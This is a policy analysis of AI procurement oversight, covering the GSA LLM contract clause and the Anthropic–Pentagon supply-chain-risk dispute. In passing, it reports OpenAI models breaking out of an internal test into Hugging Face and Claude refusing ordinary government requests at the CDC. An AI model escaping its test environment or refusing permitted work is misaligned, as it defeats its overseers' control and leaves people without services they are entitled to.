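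Developers respond faster to some complaints than to pressure on price. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic backed down within a week when AI researchers objected to the hidden limits it had placed on Fable. In both cases, customers wanted the company to undo a recent change, and anyone could see whether it had. The price cuts took about two months and the retention change almost three. Claude 4 took three months, but a customer that complains just after a major training run may have to wait much longer.

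Price could eventually affect training too. Miles Clements is a partner at Accel, an investment firm that has put nearly $1 billion into Anthropic. He told Hammond that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier" and expects the largest models increasingly to become showcases. If he is right, then in Hao and Merrill's model few customers would still be waiting for higher quality, so a developer would earn less from a huge training run and should train a smaller model.

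Customers might therefore slow the growth of frontier models by being content with cheaper ones. Some people who worry about AI would welcome that, but it would be a side effect of saving money and would not make developers test their models more carefully. There is also little sign of it yet, as most of what Ramp's customers spent on tokens in October still went to the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

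### When developers paused training

In 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft first. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that such pauses can delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. OpenAI also paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face.

These pauses changed how the companies developed models, as the fourth premise requires, but there is no sign that customers asked for them. The billing company could not have known that Anthropic had a training run to pause, and it could not have compared Anthropic's security with OpenAI's. Commercial motives may still have mattered. A thief who copied Anthropic's model could offer it for much less, so Anthropic had reason to protect the model to preserve its own sales. OpenAI may have feared that customers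 would leave, but after such a serious accident it also had good reason to stop and find out what had gone wrong.

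## How government contract terms turn a purchase into oversight

The fifth premise is that procurement rules can supply what the market lacks. These rules amount to oversight only if the government can observe what the developer does, set requirements for it and enforce them. A government that can't check compliance has to take the developer's word for it, and even if it finds a violation, it can only complain like any other customer unless it can enforce the requirements.

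The main American example is a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) put into effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA negotiates contracts for much of the federal government. The clause covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.

### From the White House to the contract

Public agencies can buy from GSA's catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, on terms GSA has already agreed with the seller. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which state and local governments can also buy there, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. A small agency that could not bargain with OpenAI on its own gets the terms GSA obtained.

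The policy behind the clause comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs federal agencies. In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the impact of AI they use for high-stakes decisions. M-25-22 gives them instructions for buying AI, which include preferring American systems and avoiding dependence on one vendor.

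A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. According to an analysis published on Mondaq (2026), OMB made compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", which could expose contractors that don't comply to fraud claims.

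These memoranda bind agencies, so a developer takes on a duty only when an agency writes one into a contract. The GSA clause does this with standard wording.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets its officials depart from the agency's published regulations across a class of contracts. Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026), the agency's memo on such deviations, commits GSA to formal rule-making later. So Congress did not vote on the clause, and GSA began using it before finishing the usual procedure for a regulation.

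In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said that GSA "should have done this properly in the first place". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, replied that the government had gone too long without protections and that industry had had a fair chance to comment. Tillipman seems right about the consultation, since GSA took two rounds of comments. But GSA can withdraw a deviation without a vote, so a developer has less reason to reorganise its work around a deviation than around a statute.

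The clause applies if an agency buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and if government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. A construction company that repairs a federal courthouse and uses ChatGPT to write its own emails is exempt. Officials can add the clause to existing contracts, but under GSA's rules they must give the contractor something in return.

### What an agency gets to see

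The government's power to observe comes mostly from notices that contractors must send. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of learning about it.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the contractor has a separate seven-day deadline to disclose a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, makes its answers more biased or less truthful, or harms its performance. If Anthropic loosened the hacking filter on a model that an agency uses, the agency would have a right to know. But the contractor can give notice after the change, when staff may have been using the weaker version for days.

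The contractor must also report security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and send daily updates until it resolves them. According to MeriTalk, this requirement covers incidents that affect the LLM under contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The contractor must report its own material violations of the clause within 72 hours of learning of them.

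The clause also requires traceability, which means the agency must be able to see a summary of the steps the system took. For billing software, those steps might be looking up the coding rules, retrieving a patient's record and passing a draft to a second model for checking. MeriTalk notes that the requirement covers the steps the system recorded, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. GSA was probably sensible not to require such an explanation, because nobody can yet supply one reliably.

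Finally, the government can run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Under the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), agencies would use their own benchmarks on the system as configured for government users, and they would not have to disclose their methods. Secrecy helps because a developer can't train a model to pass questions it has never seen. But according to the analysis carried by Mondaq, it also leaves a vendor unable to challenge a bad test before the government acts on the result.

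These tests give an agency more information than most customers have, but like any test of the product, they reveal little about what the developer does in its laboratory.

### What an agency can do about it

The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time. The June draft allowed a suspension to last only until the vendor had dealt with a performance problem. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the firmer wording because these tools "can often behave in unexpected ways". An agency whose staff rely on the model would still hesitate to suspend it, as a private customer would.

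The clause's financial penalties are limited. If the government terminates a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $600,000 order, that is at most $150,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. The main penalty is therefore the loss of government business, and how much that matters depends on the share of the developer's revenue that comes from government.

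Government buyers have much more power over the wording of the contract than private customers, who usually have to accept whatever new terms the developer publishes. The clause overrides any commercial terms that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's (2026) comparison of the drafts. GSA's standard terms for commercial purchases, reproduced in Koses's memo, also stop a supplier from unilaterally revising its own terms to raise the government's prices or cut its level of service. The supplier can't suspend the government's rights during a dispute, except as the contract allows.

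### How the clause changed after comments

GSA published its first widely discussed draft on 6 March 2026, a revision on 17 June, and the version now in force on 28 September. The summer consultation alone drew more than 75 comments.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor sells to an agency or uses in its work for one | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM is a material feature, and government data goes directly into or comes out of it |
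| Refusals | No refusals based on the vendor's own policies; licence for any lawful purpose | Narrower licence | No ban on such refusals |
| Foreign technology | No components that non-US entities make, develop or control | Preference for LLMs from US-incorporated companies | Preference for systems developed and run in the US |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Duty to ensure that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
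| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate terms for four roles in the supply chain | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Removal costs | Contractor pays, without a cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

The March draft would have affected safeguards most by barring models from refusing government requests on the basis of the developer's own policies. The Pentagon had just demanded that Anthropic give it similar freedom, and the draft would have extended that demand to every AI vendor on the Schedule. EFF objected that companies would have to disable guardrails they considered necessary, for a government that had often interpreted its surveillance powers loosely.

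One argument for the ban is that courts and Congress can hold an agency to account, so it is odd for a private company to decide which lawful work the agency may do. But developers also make models refuse when the answers would be unreliable. The analysis on Mondaq points out that removing those refusals could breach the same draft's requirement for truthful answers.

Even in this draft, GSA wrote that the ban must not be read as requiring a developer to retrain a model or change its weights, the parameters that training produces. The ban applied to the filters and instructions around the model.

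The ban on foreign components failed because hardly any AI system could have complied. According to the same analysis, an American company may use training data labelled in Kenya, open-source code from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan. GSA replaced the ban with a preference for American systems. Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified the LLM at a foreign government's request.

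GSA's neutrality terms were stricter in the June draft than in the March one. In September, GSA dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and the demand for a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". Tillipman said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Contractors must still supply documents about their testing against the principles if an agency requests them.

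This leaves some room for political misuse. McSherry said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and an official could suspend a model for giving unwelcome answers about an election or a vaccine. Anex-Ries thinks an agency could still try to coerce a vendor, but that the final version is much harder to abuse than the earlier ones. Publishing the test criteria would reduce the risk further, but it would also help developers train their models specifically to pass the tests.

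Commenters clearly influenced the result. At a public session in July, Tillipman proposed a test for which records of government AI use deserve protection, and the final definition closely resembles it. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA adopted roughly that principle for subcontractors. Nvidia had an interest in this, since it publishes models that other companies run. Some companies wanted much bigger changes, and Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

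### A small integrator between two contracts

A flow-down term requires a contractor to impose some of its own duties on its suppliers. Suppose the billing company sells its software to veterans' hospitals for $600,000 a year and runs it on South's model through South's API. The clause applies because the software depends on an LLM and sends it patient records. South handles those records, so the billing company must get South to accept the relevant duties, such as keeping the data separate from other customers' data and not training on it.

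South offers its API on standard terms that customers accept with a click, and the billing company spends too little to get a special contract. The analysis published on Mondaq describes almost the same situation, in which a 200-person company sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The company has several options, all with drawbacks. South may sell a government version with suitable terms at a higher price. A cloud company may offer South's model through a service with FedRAMP authorisation, the federal government's security approval for cloud services, and accept the duties itself. The company could switch to North to keep $600,000 of sales, but switching would cost $400,000 in engineers' time, and North charges more. It could also stop selling to the hospitals.

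If the billing company stays with South's standard terms, it also has a problem with deadlines. Suppose South discovers a data leak and takes ten days to tell its customers, as its terms allow. If the 72 hours start when the billing company finds out, the hospitals may hear about the leak 13 days after South did. If they start when South finds out, the deadline passes a week before the billing company learns of the leak. An agreement requiring South to report leaks within a day would solve this, but the billing company can't negotiate that kind of agreement.

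South can also change its API terms, but the billing company can't materially change its government contract on its own. If South announces that it will start storing requests for 30 days, the billing company has to persuade South to make an exception, find another model or breach its contract.

The worst risk comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. If the company billed the hospitals $50,000 a month for a year while knowing that South ignored the rules, and a court treated the whole $600,000 as a loss, the company would owe $1.8 million before penalties. The Act doesn't punish honest mistakes, but "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the company can't protect itself by avoiding finding out whether South follows the rules.

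The September version is easier for the company to comply with than the March draft was. The company must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and Legal 500 explains that the company can rely on their signed statements and existing audit or certification papers. This is fairer to a company that cannot inspect South, but the agency's knowledge of South may rest on a document that South wrote about itself.

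The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, objected to the June draft, arguing that contractors can't impose terms on upstream model developers. A single small contractor can't, but if hundreds of contractors need the same terms, South can write them once and sell them as a standard government package. Flow-down probably works this way more often than through bargaining, and it works only where South thinks the package will be profitable.

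PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, raised the harder case of open-weight models, whose developers may have no contract with the companies that run them and may not know who those companies are. GSA responded by attaching the duties to whoever handles the data, so the contractor that runs the model must comply and the developer that trained it does not have to do anything.

### Conditions on origin, data, outputs and conduct

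Purchase conditions can cover a model's origin (where it comes from and who controls its maker), the handling of the buyer's data, the model's outputs, or the developer's conduct (how it trains, tests, secures and releases its models). Conditions on conduct are the kind that would protect people outside the sale from laboratory accidents or stolen models.

The GSA clause, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data", is mostly about data, with some conditions on origin and a few on outputs. Its clearest requirement on training is that the contractor use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM for accuracy and objectivity. This regulates training in order to improve the model's answers. The billing company doesn't train models itself, so it can do little about this requirement beyond choosing and configuring a model.

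A developer could therefore comply fully with the clause and still skip outside checks of a model's hacking ability, run dangerous tests on a badly isolated network, and release the model days after finishing it. The agency would have no right to object unless the problem appeared in the product or endangered its data.

The September version leaves out incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. The June draft would have required contractors to report any incident affecting a company that handles government data, which arguably covered an escape from OpenAI's own test environment. The September version requires a report only if the incident affects an LLM used under the contract and may affect government data. GSA had good reason not to make contractors report events unrelated to its data, but the change removed a term that might have given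 agencies a right to be told about accidents in a developer's internal tests.

The kind of condition also determines whether a developer can comply by changing only the version it sells to the federal government, leaving the product the same for everyone else. It can meet most conditions on data by running a separate copy of the model on approved servers, and many conditions on outputs by giving that copy different filters.

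Conditions on conduct are harder to confine to government sales, because a developer normally trains one model and then makes different versions of it. If the government required good security during training, the developer would have to secure the model that all its customers use, or pay for a second training run. Testing requirements are easier to confine. A developer could release a model to the public in March, have outsiders test it in April and sell it to the government in May. To prevent this, the government would have to require testing before the model is released to anyone.

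### What California and the European Union require

California's 2024 purchasing guidelines focus on disclosure. A bidder must tell the state if its product contains generative AI, including AI from a supplier, and fill in a fact sheet about it. The department buying the product then assesses the risk. The billing company would therefore have to reveal that it uses South's model before selling to a state hospital, so the hospital would know whose model it was getting. The guidelines do much less to set requirements for how South trains or tests the model.

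California regulated developers through legislation instead. SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These duties apply whether or not a developer sells to California's government.

The European Union offers public buyers optional model contract clauses for AI, which a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants, and a lighter version is for other systems.

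The high-risk version gives the buyer more power than the GSA clause does to observe development and set requirements for it. The supplier must run a risk management system throughout the product's life, control the quality of the data used to train and test it, and keep technical documentation and logs. The buyer can audit whether the supplier complies. Enforcement depends on the rest of the contract, because the model clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the parties.

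The same difficulty arises with integrators, though. If the billing company signs these clauses with a Dutch hospital, it can document how it tested its own software and let the hospital audit that work, but it can't give the hospital's auditors access to South's laboratory. For the clauses to cover South's training, the company would need matching rights in its contract with South, and South has no more reason to grant them to a small European integrator than to a small American one.

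### A safety review before the sale

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring safety reviews of frontier developers that seek government contracts. This would place a condition directly on the developer's conduct, instead of relying on an integrator to pass duties up the supply chain.

How much oversight this created would depend on what reviewers could examine and when. If they only read documents the developer had already published, they would learn little more than any customer could. They would learn far more if they could test unreleased models, inspect the security of training systems and read reports of past accidents. Refusing the contract would then be a strong way to enforce the requirements before the sale. After the sale, the government would also need a right to repeat the review, because a developer that was careful with one model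 might rush the next.

The rule would also have to cover indirect sales. Otherwise, South could fail the review and lose little, because it could still supply the hospitals through the billing company's software. But if the rule covered every product built on South's model, integrators that had never heard of the review could lose their contracts if South failed it.

The usual objection to tougher terms is that they would leave the government with fewer suppliers. In its comments on the March draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the government, warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies away and leave government "less, not more, secure". Its members would gain from lighter terms, but the argument has some merit, because agencies would have to use weaker models if the best developers refused the terms.

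Whether AI developers would stop selling to the government depends on how much the review costs and how much they sell. Suppose the review costs a developer $20 million a year and half of its government revenue is profit. The developer should stay if it sells the government more than $40 million a year. A company that sells $10 million would leave, so requiring the review of every AI vendor would drive away many small ones. Limiting it to frontier developers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, avoids most of that loss.

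Waiting for a review could cost a developer more than the review itself. If the delay cost $440 million a year in lost sales, as in the earlier example of delayed releases, the developer would need more than $900 million a year in revenue from its government contracts to justify keeping them. The government could keep the delay short by starting the review during training, if it had enough expert staff.

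Political misuse is a greater danger here than under the GSA clause, because an administration that controlled the review could fail a developer for its political opposition and call the decision a safety finding. Written criteria, reviewers outside the purchasing agency and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder but would also slow the review.

Congress could reduce this danger by setting the criteria in law, which a new administration could not change by memorandum. But if Congress were willing to legislate on how developers test their models, it could require the same review of all of them. A purchasing rule, even a statutory one, does not bind a developer that is willing to give up government sales.

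## When the buyer wants fewer safeguards: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to use its purchasing power as a customer to make Anthropic drop its remaining limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government did much more than take its business elsewhere.

### From a contract to a ban

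*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a mostly undisputed history. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

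The Pentagon's usage policy for Claude was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this policy because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model the Pentagon had installed.

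In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the same permission into every Pentagon contract for AI services. (GSA's March draft would have imposed a similar term on civilian suppliers.)

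Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Press articles that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

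On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

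The formal exclusion followed on 3 March, under two separate laws. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, had just described the company in a memo as an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

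### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's. OpenAI also said it would keep control of a "safety layer" around its models. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this layer "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. xAI had agreed to all lawful uses a few days before OpenAI did, and in April the press reported a similar agreement with Google.

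Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and he was right. A buyer that wants a safeguard removed needs only one capable developer to agree. If four developers each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the buyer would have a 59% chance of finding one that accepted. One developer's refusal therefore protects outsiders only if its rivals refuse too, or if their models are too weak for the job.

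Anthropic's government customers disliked its terms but still wanted its best models, and replacing Claude was harder than signing new contracts. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

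### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the laws behind the two designations send challenges to different places.

The older law, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried about foreign suppliers tampering with military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before using it, the defense secretary must find that less intrusive measures would not be enough and tell Congress which ones he considered.

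The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose main provision here is Section 4713 of Title 41. It refers to "any person" where the older law refers to an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of "or otherwise subvert".

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on the older law on 27 August and set aside the designation. Lin found that Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but its lawyers dropped that argument once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to installed models. They argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

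Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo complained about the company's hostility "through the press", and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the newer law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

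Katsas was particularly concerned that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some government requests. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

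The two judges' accounts of the technology are compatible. An installed model doesn't change, as Lin said, but Anthropic could train the next one differently, as Katsas said. The judges disagree about how much protection the Pentagon gets from testing a model before installing it. Tests would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military tasks but could miss one that refused only in rare circumstances.

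The two courts also disagree about motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, noting that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy. The contract term is a plausible reason for removing Claude from military systems, but a much less plausible one for telling contractors to have no dealings with Anthropic at all, a measure at issue in Lin's case.

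Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under that reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could "deny" the government its service, which might be enough to make the company a supply chain risk.

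Henderson's reading seems better. Nearly every supplier arranges how its product works, so "manipulate" excludes very little unless it implies some kind of deception. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" when it could have copied the older law's narrower wording.

| Measure | What it prohibits | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's announcement | Any federal agency using Anthropic's technology | Lin granted a permanent injunction |
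| Hegseth's announcement | Military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under the older law | Anthropic supplying national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the newer law | Claude in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

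Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. The two sides had not announced a settlement by then, and Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

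The Pentagon's case rests partly on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the military's budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of a new technology (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

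The Pentagon's case also rests on reliability. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. They may have meant this as a concession, but it would work poorly during a missile attack. Anthropic could also add to its two current restrictions. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

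Anthropic's case begins with its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human, and a manufacturer that believes this has good reason not to sell its product for that purpose. The argument weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon could answer it by running its own tests.

The surveillance restriction has a different justification, because the danger comes from a model that works well. Much surveillance law dates from a time when the government could collect far more information than its staff could read. A model could combine millions of people's purchases, movements and messages into individual profiles, and each step might be lawful. "All lawful uses" is therefore a weak limit where the law predates this capability, especially when the government's own lawyers decide in secret what is lawful.

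Neither side's best argument shows that the other had to sign. The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, and a company can reasonably decline to sell for a use it thinks is dangerous. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose one. If they had parted ways at that point, the Pentagon would have lost a good model and Anthropic would have lost a small part of its revenue.

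The two sides also partly disagree about what Anthropic refused. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and managing a battlefield. RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development. Michael may have been describing the commercial terms that apply to ordinary contractors, but his version makes the refusal sound much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

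### How much money was at stake

Government contracts brought in under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, or less than about $440 million a year at the revenue rate of the first nine months of 2026. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of revenue, so ending it would by itself have put little pressure on the company.

Anthropic nevertheless told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be more than four times its total revenue from government. Most of the loss would have come from private companies that also sell to the military and would have had to choose between it and Anthropic. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from these customers.

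By threatening Anthropic's other customers, the government increased its bargaining power about twentyfold, according to the earlier calculation of what a threat to leave is worth. If half of any lost revenue would have been profit, losing the Pentagon agreement would cost Anthropic up to $50 million a year, while losing $2 billion of sales would cost $1 billion.

More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is not a military agency, so the exclusion affected business outside its formal scope.

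Anthropic's losses are much less certain. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions in missed business, but no court has established that figure. Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the rest and described Anthropic's exposure as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

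Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly, and by September its valuation had passed $900 billion. The appeals court cited this as a reason to doubt that the designation had ruined Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave such evidence little weight because most of the growth came after the injunction. Her caution is sensible, but the Pentagon exclusion stayed in force throughout and didn't stop Anthropic from growing.

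### Did the dispute win Anthropic customers?

The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 19.5% in January to 34.4% in April. That rise alone doesn't show that companies were rewarding Anthropic for standing up to the government.

The timing only modestly supports this. The share rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, 6.2 in March and 3.8 in April. Trump and Hegseth made their announcements on the second-to-last day of February, so nearly all of that month's rise came before them. If March's rise would otherwise have matched the average of February's and April's, the dispute and everything else specific to March together added about two of the roughly 15 points gained over the three months.

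New products could explain much of the rise. Anthropic had released Cowork, an agent for office work, in January and a new flagship model, Opus 4.6, in early February. Its coding tool was spreading through companies at the same time. Businesses often try a new product for a few weeks before paying, so a February release could lead to subscriptions in March. The publicity may also have led people who had barely heard of Claude to try it, and their purchases would not reflect a judgment about surveillance.

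A better test would compare businesses that heard about the dispute with similar ones that didn't, or companies that sell to the military with those that don't. Ramp's published totals don't allow either comparison, but they do show that new customers far outnumbered any lost because of the dispute.

### The boycott of OpenAI

Consumers reacted faster than businesses. Since early February, a campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel ChatGPT because of an OpenAI executive's political donations, and the Pentagon deal gave it a much bigger audience. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. Downloads of Claude rose by about half that day, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States.

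A one-day jump in uninstalls is weak evidence of how many people left for good, because only a small share of users uninstall an app on a normal day. Within days the organisers claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a message. Even the full 1.5 million would have been about 0.2% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users at the time.

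Paying subscribers matter more to OpenAI's revenue, and the company had about 50 million. If all 1.5 million participants had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscribers and $360 million, more than the $200 million maximum value of its existing Pentagon agreement. The real loss was probably far smaller, but public figures don't show how many people cancelled or came back.

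The protest may still have had an effect. On 2 March, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company announced new wording that barred intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's own staff also put pressure on the company, and some later joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic in court. It is hard to say whether OpenAI changed the contract because of its customers, its employees or the bad press.

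Customers who demanded that change would have met most of the definition of a governance lever, since they wanted a particular limit and got a version of it within days. But OpenAI changed only its contract with the Pentagon, not how it trained or tested its models, and outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon keeps to the new terms.

### Declining to buy and punishing a seller

The Pentagon got some of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining. Before anyone threatened it, Anthropic offered to give up most of its restrictions on military use, although the two sides never signed the contract. Anthropic refused to give up the last two restrictions, even after threats that put far more money at risk.

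A developer that cared only about profit would probably have accepted, unless it expected to win in court or to gain enough customers from the publicity. Anthropic told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. Some developers will therefore keep a safeguard even when it considerably hurts their business. Buyers that want better safety can't count on such resolve to help them, because a developer could refuse an outside inspection just as stubbornly.

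The pressure may affect other developers more than it affected Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government meant to make a public example of the company, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. Another developer deciding whether to object to a military use now has to consider its sales to every defense contractor as well as its Pentagon contract.

The appeals court's reasoning also makes it riskier for a developer to train a restriction into a model than to put it only in writing. A trained restriction can count as manipulation, while a written one leaves the product working as the buyer expects. Trained restrictions are often more effective, because they don't depend on the user keeping a promise. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military business has a reason to leave them out of the models it sells to the Pentagon.

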